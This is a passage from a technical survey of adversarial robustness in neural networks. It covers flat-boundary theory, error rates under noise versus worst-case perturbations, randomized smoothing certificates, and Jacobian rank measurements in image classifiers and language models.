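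When d = 3,072, a = 0.1 and the spread is even, so that A = 1, the classifier mislabels at most one point in ten million, although the balls overlap heavily. All but one point in ten million are vulnerable to a perturbation of length 0.2. Random perturbations up to five times as long, with length at most 1, cause an error at most 2.1% of the time. This 2.1% bound is loose, as a direct calculation with the Gaussian approximation gives about one error in 23,000.

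All three results follow from the same fact about high-dimensional balls. The first coordinate of a random point in a ball of radius 1 is typically within about 1/√d of the centre's, which is 0.018 here. Almost every data point is therefore about 0.1 from the boundary, so the classifier labels it correctly, but an attacker can still move it across. A random perturbation of length 1 also moves the point only about 0.018 along the first axis, so it rarely crosses the boundary. An attacker can find the right direction directly from the gradient of a standard training loss, which points along that axis.

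The gap between average-case and worst-case sensitivity disappears if the data come right up to the boundary. Sutton and colleagues also analyse two half-balls whose flat faces meet at the boundary, so that the classes are separable but have no space between them. Typical points are then about 1/√d from the boundary, and a random perturbation of length 1 moves them about that far towards or away from it. In high dimensions, such a perturbation changes the label about a quarter of the time, however large d is. Random noise therefore misses the vulnerability only when the distance to the boundary is large compared with the step length divided by √d, which a modest margin is enough to ensure in high dimensions.

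Real images probably violate the model's density condition, because they fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. This weakens the model's explanation of why images lie near a boundary. It has little effect on the explanation of why random steps miss, since Sutton and colleagues prove that result for a single point near a flat boundary without any assumption about the data. They also extend the model to arbitrary data distributions and to boundaries whose deviation from a plane has limited slope, although the resulting bounds depend on how often the data fall near the boundary.

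The rarity bound also assumes that the perturbation's length stays fixed as d grows. If the size per coordinate stays fixed instead, the probability of an error might not shrink.

### Random perturbations of trained networks

Sutton and colleagues tested a separate trained network on each of the 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. For each image, they scaled 2,000 random perturbations to multiples of the length of a successful attack along the loss gradient, and counted the image as sensitive if any perturbation changed its predicted label.

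When random perturbations were the same length as the attack, no more than 0.26% of the attackable test images were sensitive to them for any pair of classes. At ten times that length, the share ranged from 4.7% for deer and horses to 58.8% for dogs and trucks. Even for a sensitive image, most random perturbations usually leave the label unchanged. At the tenfold length, 83 of 2,000 perturbations changed the label of one cat image, and about four of 2,000 changed the label of one aeroplane image.

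At the larger scales, the networks failed far more often than the flat-boundary theory predicts, assuming the attack's length equals the distance to the boundary. For a flat boundary and 3,072 inputs, Sutton and colleagues' bound implies that a random perturbation ten times as long as that distance crosses the boundary at most once in ten million tries. With 2,000 tries per image, at most 0.02% of images should fail, but the median reported earlier for nine of the pairs was 40.6%. A flat boundary would also give the same failure rate for every pair of classes, because only the ratio of the perturbation's length to the distance matters.

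One likely reason is that the attack searched along a single gradient direction, so its length is only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary. If the boundary is flat, 2,000 random steps have an even chance of producing at least one error when each is about 16 times as long as the true distance. Steps ten times the attack's length would have the same chance if the true distance were about 60% of that length, which is plausible for many images.

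This explanation is less convincing for ImageNet, where 2.5% of the attackable images failed for ResNet50 and 1.4% for VGG-19 at the tenfold scale. With 150,528 inputs, the true distance would have to be less than about 9% of the attack's length to give an even chance of an error. The boundaries may also bend towards the images, or large amounts of noise may shift a network's output in ways that the gradient doesn't capture. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities, but it does show that the √d factor describes trained networks less accurately over long random steps than over the shorter steps that Fawzi and colleagues measured.

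*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) compared adversarial and random perturbations of the same Euclidean length on 1,000 test images, using one adversarial direction and 100 random directions for each image. The researchers gradually turned each random direction towards the adversarial one and recorded when the classifier failed. For most images, accuracy stayed high at first and then dropped steeply. For a small group of images close to the decision boundary, the classifier already failed under random perturbations, and accuracy fell more gradually.

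A flat boundary produces such a threshold. If the perturbation is twice as long as the shortest route to the boundary, it crosses whenever it lies within 60 degrees of that route, because the cosine of 60 degrees is one half. The directions that cross therefore form a cap on the sphere of all directions. In thousands of dimensions, nearly all directions lie within a few degrees of perpendicular to that route, so the cap contains almost none of them. The steep drop is consistent with a flat boundary but doesn't prove that the boundary is flat, since other shapes can also produce a threshold.

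The gap between average-case and worst-case sensitivity doesn't depend on having a decision boundary. In *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes in Robustified, but Not Standard*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) studied models that predict how strongly a part of the human visual system responds to a picture. These models linearly combine an image network's internal features to match brain scans, so their output is a continuous number. Attacks too small for people to notice changed the predicted responses drastically. As a control, the researchers shuffled the attack noise, which kept its size and statistical properties but destroyed its arrangement across the picture. The shuffled noise had little or no effect, so the size of the changes alone could not explain the result.

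The decision boundary of a trained network can come close to an image in several directions at once. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports distances to the boundary along a series of axes, ordered from the nearest boundary point to the farthest, and the distances rise smoothly from one axis to the next. If the boundary were a single flat surface, any axis perpendicular to the shortest route would run parallel to it and never meet it.

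Random perturbations can also miss all of these directions. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image had a thousand flat boundaries around it, all at the same distance. The chance that a random step of ten times that distance crosses at least one would be at most a thousand times the chance for a single boundary, or about one in 70,000.

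## What errors under random noise reveal about the nearest error

Random noise rarely lands on the error nearest to an input, but how often noise causes errors can indicate how far away the nearest error is. Researchers can therefore estimate worst-case sensitivity from an average-case measurement, and can also use this relationship to build classifiers with guaranteed resistance to attack.

### The flat-boundary formula

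Suppose a classifier labels an image correctly and its decision boundary is flat, at a distance D from the image. If we add Gaussian noise of scale σ to every coordinate, only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can change the label. This component is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, however many inputs there are. The label changes when the component carries the image further than D towards the boundary, so the error rate is μ = Φ(−D/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t. Solving for D gives

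D = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, consider a 1% error rate under noise with σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, the nearest error is 0.23 away. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs, this noise has a typical length of 5.54, so a typical noisy image is 24 times as far away as the nearest error. The number of inputs affects only the length of the noise. With three inputs, the typical length would be 0.17, and the nearest error would still be 0.23 away.

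The next table applies the formula to other error rates.

| Error rate under noise | Distance to the boundary | Typical noise length divided by that distance (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28σ | 43 |
| 1% | 2.33σ | 24 |
| 0.1% | 3.09σ | 18 |
| 1 in a million | 4.75σ | 12 |
| 1 in 10¹⁵ | 7.94σ | 7 |

Doubling the distance to the nearest error from 2.33σ to about 4.7σ requires reducing the error rate from one in a hundred to about one in a million. Ford and colleagues calculate that, even with σ as large as 0.6, the error rate must be below 1 in 10¹⁵ for the nearest error to be more than 5 away. An ImageNet network they trained on noise of that scale still mislabelled 40% of noisy test images.

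### Tests on trained networks

Ford and colleagues tested the formula on networks with curved boundaries, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks trained on ordinary, noisy or adversarial images. For each test image, they found the noise scale that gave a 1% error rate. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss while keeping the perturbation within a size limit. Most results were close to the flat-boundary prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors further away than predicted. Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are about as close as one should expect from the error rates under noise, so a strangely shaped boundary isn't needed to explain them.

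The agreement is only approximate. The attack can miss the nearest error, so its distances are upper bounds. The prediction can also be wrong for an individual image. For a photograph of a panda, noise with σ = 0.08 produced the label "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time, which predicts a distance of 0.246 to the nearest such error. An attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. An attack allowed any wrong label found an error at 0.024, where the network labeled the panda an indri, a kind of lemur. The error rate for one wrong label therefore can't rule out a much closer error with a different label.

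According to the formula, a defence that moves the boundary away from the data should also reduce errors under noise, which gives an easy check on proposed defences. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences this way, such as compressing the image before classifying it, and none improved accuracy under noise. Other researchers had already shown that these defences only made the gradient useless to attackers and left the errors in place.

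But a defence can fail this check and still work against some attacks. One adversarially trained MNIST network resists small changes to every pixel, apparently by thresholding brightness, so that a small change to a pixel matters only if it moves the pixel across the threshold. Under noise with σ = 0.3, the network labelled only 78.2% of images correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Large noise pushes many pixels across the threshold, so the network responds to it very differently than to small changes.

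### A bound that needs no flat boundary

If the boundary can have any shape, the error rate under noise does not determine the distance from the clean image to the nearest error. Suppose a classifier is correct within a distance of 5.71 from a CIFAR-10 image and wrong everywhere further away. Noise with σ = 0.1 is longer than 5.71 about 1% of the time, so the error rate is about 1%, and the formula would put the nearest error at 0.23 instead of 5.71. The formula can also overestimate the distance. A tiny pocket of errors beside the clean image would hardly affect the error rate, because noise would almost never land in it.

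There is, however, a bound on the distance from the noisy images to the nearest error, whatever the shape of the boundary. Let E be the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and let μ be the probability that Gaussian noise of scale σ moves a given image into E. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality states that, for every ε ≥ 0,

probability that the noisy image is within ε of E ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ),

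with equality when E is everything on one side of a flat boundary. If μ is less than ½, the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is therefore at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). If μ is ½ or more, the median distance is zero.

The inequality resembles the fact that a disc has the shortest perimeter of all plane figures with a given area. Among sets of errors with the same probability under Gaussian noise, a set with a flat boundary gains the least probability when we add every point within ε of it. A flat boundary therefore keeps the noisy images as far from the errors as possible for a given error rate.

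With a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy images are within 0.23 of an error, and at least 95% are within 0.4. This bound holds even when the clean image is far from any error. In the example where every error is at least 5.71 from the clean image, a typical noisy image is 5.54 from the clean image and so only 0.17 from an error. Attackers usually start from clean images, so the bound alone doesn't prove that they will succeed.

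Ford and colleagues compared five networks with the bound by making 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and attacking each copy to find a nearby error. The median distances to these errors were close to the largest the bound allows. The nearest errors could therefore be much further from noisy images only if the networks made fewer errors under noise.

### Two concentric spheres

An earlier study, *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), used data for which a similar inequality applies to the clean inputs themselves. It trained networks to tell whether a point came from a sphere of radius 1 or a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. The points were spread evenly over both spheres, in 500 dimensions. After training on 50 million points, one network made no errors on 20 million new ones. Yet an attack that could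 move a point only along its own sphere found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues proved that, for any classifier with error rate μ on the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of order Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n. This average distance is greatest when the errors form a cap, the part of the sphere on one side of a flat cut. In high dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface is close to its equator, so even a cap covering 1% of the surface is close to most points.

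In 500 dimensions, this limit is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.23 for an error rate of one in ten million. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks with three architectures and various amounts of data. Whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the limit.

Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid, described by 500 coefficients. It classifies both spheres perfectly if every coefficient is between 0.59 and 1. Training found a perfect solution when the supply of new points was unlimited, but with only a million training points, most coefficients ended up outside that range. The network still made no errors on 20 million random points. At a random point, the errors in the coefficients largely average out, but an attacker can cause a misclassification by moving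 the point towards an axis whose coefficient is wrong. When they instead started training from a perfect solution, the average loss fell while the worst-case loss rose, and adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps.

The perfect solution shows that high dimension alone does not make adversarial examples unavoidable in this task. The theorem only bounds how far away the nearest error can be if the classifier makes some errors. Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, contrasts such arguments with bounds that depend only on each class's data distribution. Those bounds can establish vulnerability even for a classifier that makes no errors on ordinary data.

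### When noise finds no errors

This link is consistent with experiments in which thousands of random perturbations cause no error. Random noise with a norm ten times the distance to a flat boundary changes the label of a CIFAR-10 image only about once in 70 million tries, so a test with 2,000 noisy copies would almost certainly find no error.

If 2,000 noisy copies of an image all keep the correct label, we can be 99.9% confident that the true error rate is below 0.35%. A flat boundary must then be at least 2.7σ away, but for CIFAR-10 this still allows an error about 20 times closer to the image than the noisy copies are. To estimate the distance, we can increase the noise until errors appear, as Ford and colleagues did.

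These estimates assume a flat boundary, and the networks of Sutton and colleagues failed under long random steps more often than that assumption predicts.

### Randomized smoothing

A low error rate under noise doesn't guarantee that a classifier resists attacks, because it could still have small pockets of errors. However, randomized smoothing uses this "base" classifier to build a new one for which a low error rate under noise does provide that guarantee. The new classifier adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs the base classifier on each noisy copy and returns the most common label. Lecuyer and colleagues proved a guarantee for this method, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) later proved the strongest one possible.

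Suppose that, under noise of scale σ, the base classifier returns the most likely label with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. Then no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the smoothed classifier's label. For example, if σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.8 and p_B = 0.1, the certified radius R is 0.25 × (0.84 + 1.28), or 0.53. If p_A rises to 0.99 and p_B falls to 0.01, the radius becomes 1.16.

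With two classes, the radius simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Among all base classifiers that return the top label with probability p_A around the original image, the one whose probability falls the most under a given perturbation of length r has a flat boundary perpendicular to the perturbation, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from the image. Moving the image a distance r towards this boundary reduces the probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ). This is still above ½ if r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), so the top label still wins the vote. A longer perturbation would change the vote for this base classifier, so p_A alone can't guarantee a larger radius.

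If μ = 1 − p_A, the radius R is −σΦ⁻¹(μ), the same expression as before. It is an upper bound on the median distance from a noisy image to the base classifier's nearest error, and a lower bound on the distance from the clean image to any change in the smoothed classifier's label. If the base classifier is linear, smoothing doesn't change its labels, and R equals the distance to the boundary.

The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier. Suppose the base classifier is correct everywhere except in a tiny pocket 0.01 from an image. Noise almost never lands in the pocket, so the smoothed classifier can have a large certified radius, but a perturbation of size 0.01 can still fool the base classifier. The smoothed classifier avoids this error by taking a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input, which requires running the base classifier many times for each prediction.

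Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 noisy copies of the input and use a lower confidence bound. Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Even if every copy gets the same label, the method can certify a radius of only about 3.2σ with 10,000 copies, 3.8σ with 100,000, and 4.4σ with a million.

A larger σ allows larger certified radii but makes the images harder to recognise. High-resolution images tolerate more noise per coordinate. For example, averaging each four-by-four block of pixels turns a 224-by-224 image into a 56-by-56 one and reduces the noise scale to a quarter. A higher-resolution image can therefore have a larger certified radius, although the formula does not include the number of input coordinates.

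### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Cohen and colleagues reached 49% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5. At σ = 0.5, the noise added to an ImageNet picture has a length of about 194, so the base classifier must recognise objects under perturbations hundreds of times longer than those it protects against. Cohen and colleagues trained the base classifier on noisy images. Later researchers instead put a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, in front of a standard classifier.

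Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, noticed that the diffusion model's imperfect noise estimates distort images, and they trained the classifier on especially harmful distortions. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, used one smoothed network to choose σ for each image and another to classify the image. The guarantee holds as long as the chosen σ is constant throughout the certified region, and smoothing the first network ensures this with high probability.

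The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet.

| Euclidean radius | Cohen and colleagues | Hedayatnia and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 74% | 60.6% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 64% | 48.0% |
| 1.5 | – | 56% | 33.6% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 40% | 17.0% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 29% | – |

The first two columns use the best σ for each radius, so no single classifier achieves all the figures in either column. The third column describes a single system. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 images, so their percentages could be off by about ten points, but at most radii the improvement since 2019 is much larger.

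Choosing σ for each image has so far been a compromise on ImageNet. With a fixed σ of 0.5, the standard diffusion method that Sun and colleagues used for comparison certified 64.4% of images at radius 0.5 and 52.4% at radius 1.0, both higher than their own system's results. It certified none at radius 2.0, because with 10,000 noisy copies the method cannot certify a radius above 3.2σ, which is 1.6 when σ is 0.5. With σ = 1, it certified 24.0% at radius 2.0 but only 47.8% at radius 0.5.

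These radii are still small. A perturbation of length 1 could change a single pixel value from black to white, or 1,000 values by 8 of the 255 brightness levels. Spread evenly over an ImageNet picture's 150,528 values, it would change each by less than one level.

The method is also slow. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying ImageNet's 50,000 test images with up to 100,000 noisy copies each takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of this sampling with a calculation on a locally linear approximation of the network. It reports a certified accuracy of 81.0% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 3, against 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. This radius is measured as the sum of the absolute coordinate changes, so the guarantee is weaker than one for a Euclidean radius of 3. The result also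 depends on how well the linear approximation describes the network across the noise.

One can instead certify the network itself by limiting its Lipschitz constant. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds networks in which no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, so the logit margin gives a certified radius. This guarantee involves no sampling and has no chance of error. Its largest network, with two billion parameters, reached a certified accuracy of 22.4% on ImageNet at a radius of 1, up from 14.2% for the best earlier network of this kind. Smoothing certifies far more images at that radius, but its guarantee is probabilistic and applies to the vote over noisy copies.

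## How many directions are sensitive

The ratio of worst-case to average-case sensitivity depends on the stable rank of the Jacobian, which cannot exceed ten in a CIFAR-10 classifier because it has only ten outputs. But a network with thousands of outputs can also learn to concentrate its sensitivity on a few directions. Detecting this requires Jacobians with many rows as well as many columns.

*Neural Expansion* (2026) examines the Jacobian of a classifier's last internal layer before the class scores. This layer is wide enough to respond to more directions than there are classes. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, typically only 10 to 15 of the Jacobian's singular values were clearly above zero, so the layer responded to about as many directions as there are classes.

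### Measurements on language models

A transformer language model represents each fragment of text as a list of numbers, and every layer adds a correction to that list. In Llama 3.1 8B the list has 4,096 numbers, so the Jacobian of the final list with respect to the first is a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, and its stable rank could be as high as 4,096.

*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* reports measurements of this kind for Llama, Gemma 4 E4B and OLMo 3 7B. The researchers computed the exact Jacobian of every layer on 1,000 text samples and multiplied the layers' Jacobians together. They summarised the result by its effective rank, which is based on the share pᵢ = sᵢ²/F² that each singular value contributes to the squared Frobenius norm:

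effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

Like the stable rank, the effective rank equals k when exactly k singular values are nonzero and all k are equal. Otherwise it gives weak directions more weight, so it is never below the stable rank. The bound holds because no share exceeds p₁, so −log pᵢ is at least −log p₁ for every i. The sum in the formula is a weighted average of these terms, so it is also at least −log p₁. The effective rank is therefore at least 1/p₁, which is F²/S², the stable rank.

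The stable rank is at most the effective rank, so the effective rank gives a lower limit on the ratio of worst-case to average-case sensitivity. Llama's effective rank was 6.7, so its ratio is at least √(4,096/6.7), or about 25.

| Model | Coordinates | Effective rank | Ratio of worst case to average case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 6.7 | at least 25 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 2,560 | 5.9 | at least 21 |
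| OLMo 3 7B after training | 4,096 | 42 | at least 10 |
| OLMo 3 7B before training | 4,096 | 326 | – |

The true ratios could be much higher. The paper cites Golden's 2025 finding of stable ranks of about 1 to 3 in the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. However, he used a linearised version of the model that isn't its true derivative. With 4,096 coordinates, these stable ranks would mean ratios between 37 and 64.

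For the Llama and OLMo products, the researchers kept only the 512 largest singular values. The untrained OLMo's effective rank of 326 is close enough to that limit that the true value may be much higher, so the table gives no ratio for it. The cut-off matters less for the low figures, and Gemma's figure, which comes from a full calculation, is as low as Llama's.

OLMo has the same architecture before and after training, so training caused the fall from at least 326 to about 42. No single layer produces such a narrow bottleneck. Llama's last layer alone has an effective rank of about 436, and it drops to 6.7 only when all 32 layers are multiplied together, with the steepest fall in the early layers.

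For these Jacobians, the researchers passed each list of numbers through a layer on its own, without the preceding text, so the measurements leave out how changing one word affects the processing of others.

The researchers also investigated which property of the layers creates the bottleneck. In suitable perpendicular axes, any square matrix has its eigenvalues on the diagonal and zeros below it. The entries above the diagonal carry a change along one axis into other axes, and they can concentrate sensitivity without altering the eigenvalues. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 10) and (0, 1) has two eigenvalues of 1, but its singular values are about 10.1 and 0.1. Replacing the 10 with 0 makes both singular values 1.

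The researchers averaged each layer's Jacobian over the text samples, rescaled only the part above the diagonal, and multiplied the layers' matrices together again. The table shows the resulting effective ranks.

| Model | Part above the diagonal removed | As trained | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.4 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 314 | 55.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 |

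Replacing this part with a random matrix of the same Frobenius norm raised the effective rank to 216 in Llama and 349 in OLMo. The part's size therefore doesn't explain the bottleneck, which depends on a specific structure that the layers acquired in training.

### Image encoders and a different count

Image encoders output features instead of class scores, so the number of classes doesn't limit the rank of their Jacobians either. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* compares 26 of them, but it defines effective rank differently, as (Σsᵢ)²/Σsᵢ². This formula uses the singular values instead of their squares, so it gives weak directions even more weight than the previous definition does. The next table compares the three counts on simple examples.

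| Singular values | Stable rank | Effective rank in the language-model study | Effective rank in the image-encoder study |
|---|---|---|---|
| ten equal values | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 and 1 | 1.01 | 1.06 | 1.20 |
| each half the one before, without end | 1.33 | 2.12 | 3.00 |

The image study also estimated only the leading singular values, using 32 probe directions, so its count cannot exceed 32. On photographs, the encoders' counts ranged from 14.1 for ConvNeXt-Large to 29.9 for SwAV. These counts don't show that the encoders respond to more directions than Llama does, because Llama's count weighs weak directions differently. A count near 32 shows that the leading directions are about equally sensitive, but not how many more such directions there are.

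Comparing trained and untrained encoders is more informative, because the same ceiling applies to both. On images of random noise, the average count was 30.9 with random weights and 18.4 after training, and it fell in all 26 encoders. The drop ranged from about 2 for VICReg and Barlow Twins to 25 for ConvNeXt-Base. VICReg and Barlow Twins are trained to penalise correlations between features, whereas ConvNeXt is trained to predict class labels. The researchers argue that penalising correlations directly discourages features from all responding to the same input changes, while label prediction constrains only the directions that separate the classes.

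Responding to few directions can be a disadvantage. In one task, each encoder had to match pictures by which shape was in which position, ignoring colour. Encoders that responded to more directions tended to do better, with a correlation of 0.69.

### How depth separates singular values

Multiplying many layers together can alone make the singular values of the product very unequal. Suppose every layer stretches one fixed direction by a factor of 1.2 and leaves a second, perpendicular direction unchanged. Ten layers then stretch the first direction 6.2 times as much as the second, and thirty layers stretch it 237 times as much. Directions in real layers don't align this exactly, but the singular values can still become more unequal with depth.

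Haas, Gatine and colleagues (2026), in *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate*, prove this for a model of a ReLU network with random weights. Within one flat piece of such a network, each unit either passes its value on or outputs zero, so the Jacobian is a product of weight matrices with some rows set to zero. In their model, every layer has n units and independent Gaussian weights, and each unit is active with probability p. They also require at least r active units in each layer, because a layer with none would make the whole product zero. As the number of layers L grows,

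(1/L) log sᵢ → γᵢ for i = 1, …, r, with γ₁ > γ₂ > … > γᵣ.

The i-th singular value therefore grows or shrinks roughly like e^(γᵢL), and its ratio to the one before it tends to zero.

Haas and colleagues also give a formula for the rates γᵢ, which shows how fast this happens. With 128 units per layer, weights of variance 1/128 and no inactive units, the rates of the first and second singular values differ by only 0.004, while those of the first and 64th differ by 0.34. Over 20 layers, these differences reduce the second singular value by about 8% relative to the first, and the 64th by a factor of more than 900. Twenty layers are therefore enough to make about half the directions negligible, but it takes hundreds for one direction to dominate all the others.

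In wider networks, neighbouring singular values separate even more slowly. This may help explain why OLMo, with 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates, still had an effective rank in the hundreds before training. The theorem doesn't directly cover OLMo, because each OLMo layer adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. Adding corrections tends to keep the singular values closer together.

Separation also makes the leading directions more stable. If a product of layers stretches one direction far more than the rest, its output almost always lies close to the output direction that goes with it. Adding layers at the input end then barely changes the leading output directions. Haas and colleagues proved a version of this result for products whose singular values separate without limit. In random networks, they compared the output directions of the second half of the layers with those of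 the whole network, using a score where 1 is a perfect match. The score was 0.26 for two layers, 0.49 for ten and 0.84 for twenty.

What happens during training is less certain. Haas and colleagues derive a growth law under two assumptions: that singular values continue to depend exponentially on depth while the weights change, and that partial products of layers share their singular directions with the full product. Under those assumptions, the speed at which the k-th singular value changes is proportional to

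L · sₖ^(2 − 2/L) · gₖ,

where gₖ is the rate at which the training loss would fall if only that singular value increased. With ten layers, the exponent is 1.8, so a singular value ten times as large as another changes about 63 times as fast for the same gₖ. Useful directions that start out strong would therefore pull further ahead. The law also contains a factor that can differ between singular values, which could weaken or strengthen this effect.

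Haas and colleagues say that their theorems about random weights motivate these assumptions but do not prove that they hold during training. They don't expect the assumptions to hold for products of only a few layers. They tested the assumptions by training a ten-layer network on MNIST digits. The logarithms of its singular values still changed roughly linearly with depth, and they split into a strong group and a weak group, as one would expect if a few directions were amplified more than the rest. However, the experiment fixed in advance which units were active, whereas in an ordinary ReLU network the active units depend on the input and can change during training.

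### Compressible weights

Engineers often want a network's weights to be compressible, to save memory and computing time. A weight matrix is easy to compress if a few of its singular values dominate, because a low-rank matrix can then replace it. It is also easy to compress if a few of its rows dominate, because engineers can then delete the units that correspond to the other rows. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* that both forms of compressibility create a few highly sensitive directions that an attacker can use.

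For singular values, the reason follows from the definition of stable rank. If a weight matrix's stable rank falls from 100 to 4 while its Frobenius norm stays the same, the most it can stretch an input becomes five times as great. Barsbey and colleagues extend this to whole networks with an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, which also depends on how well the dominant directions of successive layers line up. An upper bound can't prove that a network is vulnerable, so they also tested the idea experimentally.

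They first trained a network with one hidden layer on MNIST and added a penalty on the sum of the weight matrix's singular values, which encourages a few of them to dominate. They held the Frobenius norm constant, so only the distribution of the singular values could change. A stronger penalty made the network easier to compress but sharply reduced its accuracy under attack. The attacks also aligned more closely with the dominant singular directions and caused larger changes in the network's internal features, as the explanation predicts.

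The same pattern appeared in larger convolutional networks and transformers. Adversarial training made the networks more robust overall, but the more compressible ones remained less robust than the others. The vulnerability could also carry over to a new task. Barsbey and colleagues trained a network on the 100 categories of CIFAR-100, froze everything except its final layer, and retrained that layer on CIFAR-10. The more compressible the original network was, the less robust the new classifier was.

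These results concern networks that the researchers deliberately made more compressible. They do not show that every network with concentrated sensitivity is fragile, because the spectral norm also depends on the overall scale of the weights.

### How many adversarial directions there are, and whether inputs share them

An input can have many adversarial directions even if the network has only one sensitive direction. In a two-class linear classifier, the shortest path from an input to the decision boundary runs along the weight vector w. If the boundary is at distance D, a step of length r reaches it when the cosine of the angle between the step and this path is at least D/r. The squared cosines for any set of mutually perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so at most (r/D)² of these directions can reach the boundary within a distance r.

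An attacker can achieve this maximum by arranging the directions symmetrically around w. If r is twice D, four perpendicular directions reach the boundary, each at an angle of 60 degrees to w. If r is ten times D, 100 perpendicular directions reach it, as long as the input has at least 100 coordinates. Each direction works because it has a small component along w. The number of independent adversarial directions therefore depends mainly on how large a perturbation the attacker may use, so it is a poor measure of how many directions are sensitive.

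In a deep network, the decision boundary can also bend around the input or consist of several surfaces, one for each other class. Either could add adversarial directions that a single flat boundary would not have.

Different inputs can also share sensitive directions. In a linear classifier they share them completely, because the gradient is w everywhere. A single perturbation along w can therefore push every input of one class across the boundary, although it pushes inputs of the other class further from it. In a deep network the gradient varies from input to input, so it was not obvious that one perturbation would work on many inputs, but *Universal adversarial perturbations* reported in 2016 that a single perturbation could change the labels of most natural images.

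Barsbey and colleagues offer a partial explanation of why different images share sensitive directions. In one set of fully connected networks, they made a few rows of each weight matrix increasingly dominant while keeping the Frobenius norm constant. In another set, they increased the Frobenius norm. Both changes made the networks more vulnerable to perturbations tailored to each image, but only the first made them more vulnerable to a universal perturbation. Dominant rows give different images a common weakness because the weights are the same for every input. Increasing the norm can make a network more sensitive without making its sensitive directions more alike across images.

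They also found the reverse effect. Training a network to resist universal perturbations made its dominant weights closer in size than training it to resist perturbations tailored to each image did.

### Few steep directions and very large class regions

The small number of steep directions seems hard to reconcile with a finding in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026). The paper defines a class's perceptual manifold as the set of all possible images to which a network assigns that class with a probability above 0.9. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, this set extended in about 3,060 of the 3,072 input dimensions, while natural images of a class varied mainly in about ten.

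To sample the set, they started from images of uniform random noise and repeatedly moved each one in the direction that raised the probability of the chosen class, until that probability passed 0.9. They then computed the variance λⱼ of the resulting images along each principal axis and counted dimensions by the participation ratio, (Σλⱼ)²/Σλⱼ². The ratio equals the full number of dimensions if the images vary equally along all axes, and 1 if they vary along only one.

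The same pattern held in larger networks. For a standard ResNet50, the count was over 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for natural images. CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a piece of text, had a count above 135,000 for descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom", and the count was just as high for a meaningless string of letters.

The two findings are compatible because the stable rank counts the directions in which a small step changes the output, while the participation ratio counts the directions in which a class's region extends. A region can extend furthest in directions that do not change the output.

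For example, a two-class linear classifier has one sensitive direction, w, so its stable rank is 1. If the inputs form a Gaussian cloud with equal variance in all 3,072 directions, and the boundary passes through its centre, each class is half of the cloud. Each half has 64% less variance along w than the full cloud and the same variance in the other 3,071 directions, which gives it a participation ratio of 3,071.6. Each class therefore extends in practically every dimension, even though a short step along w leads from one class to the other.

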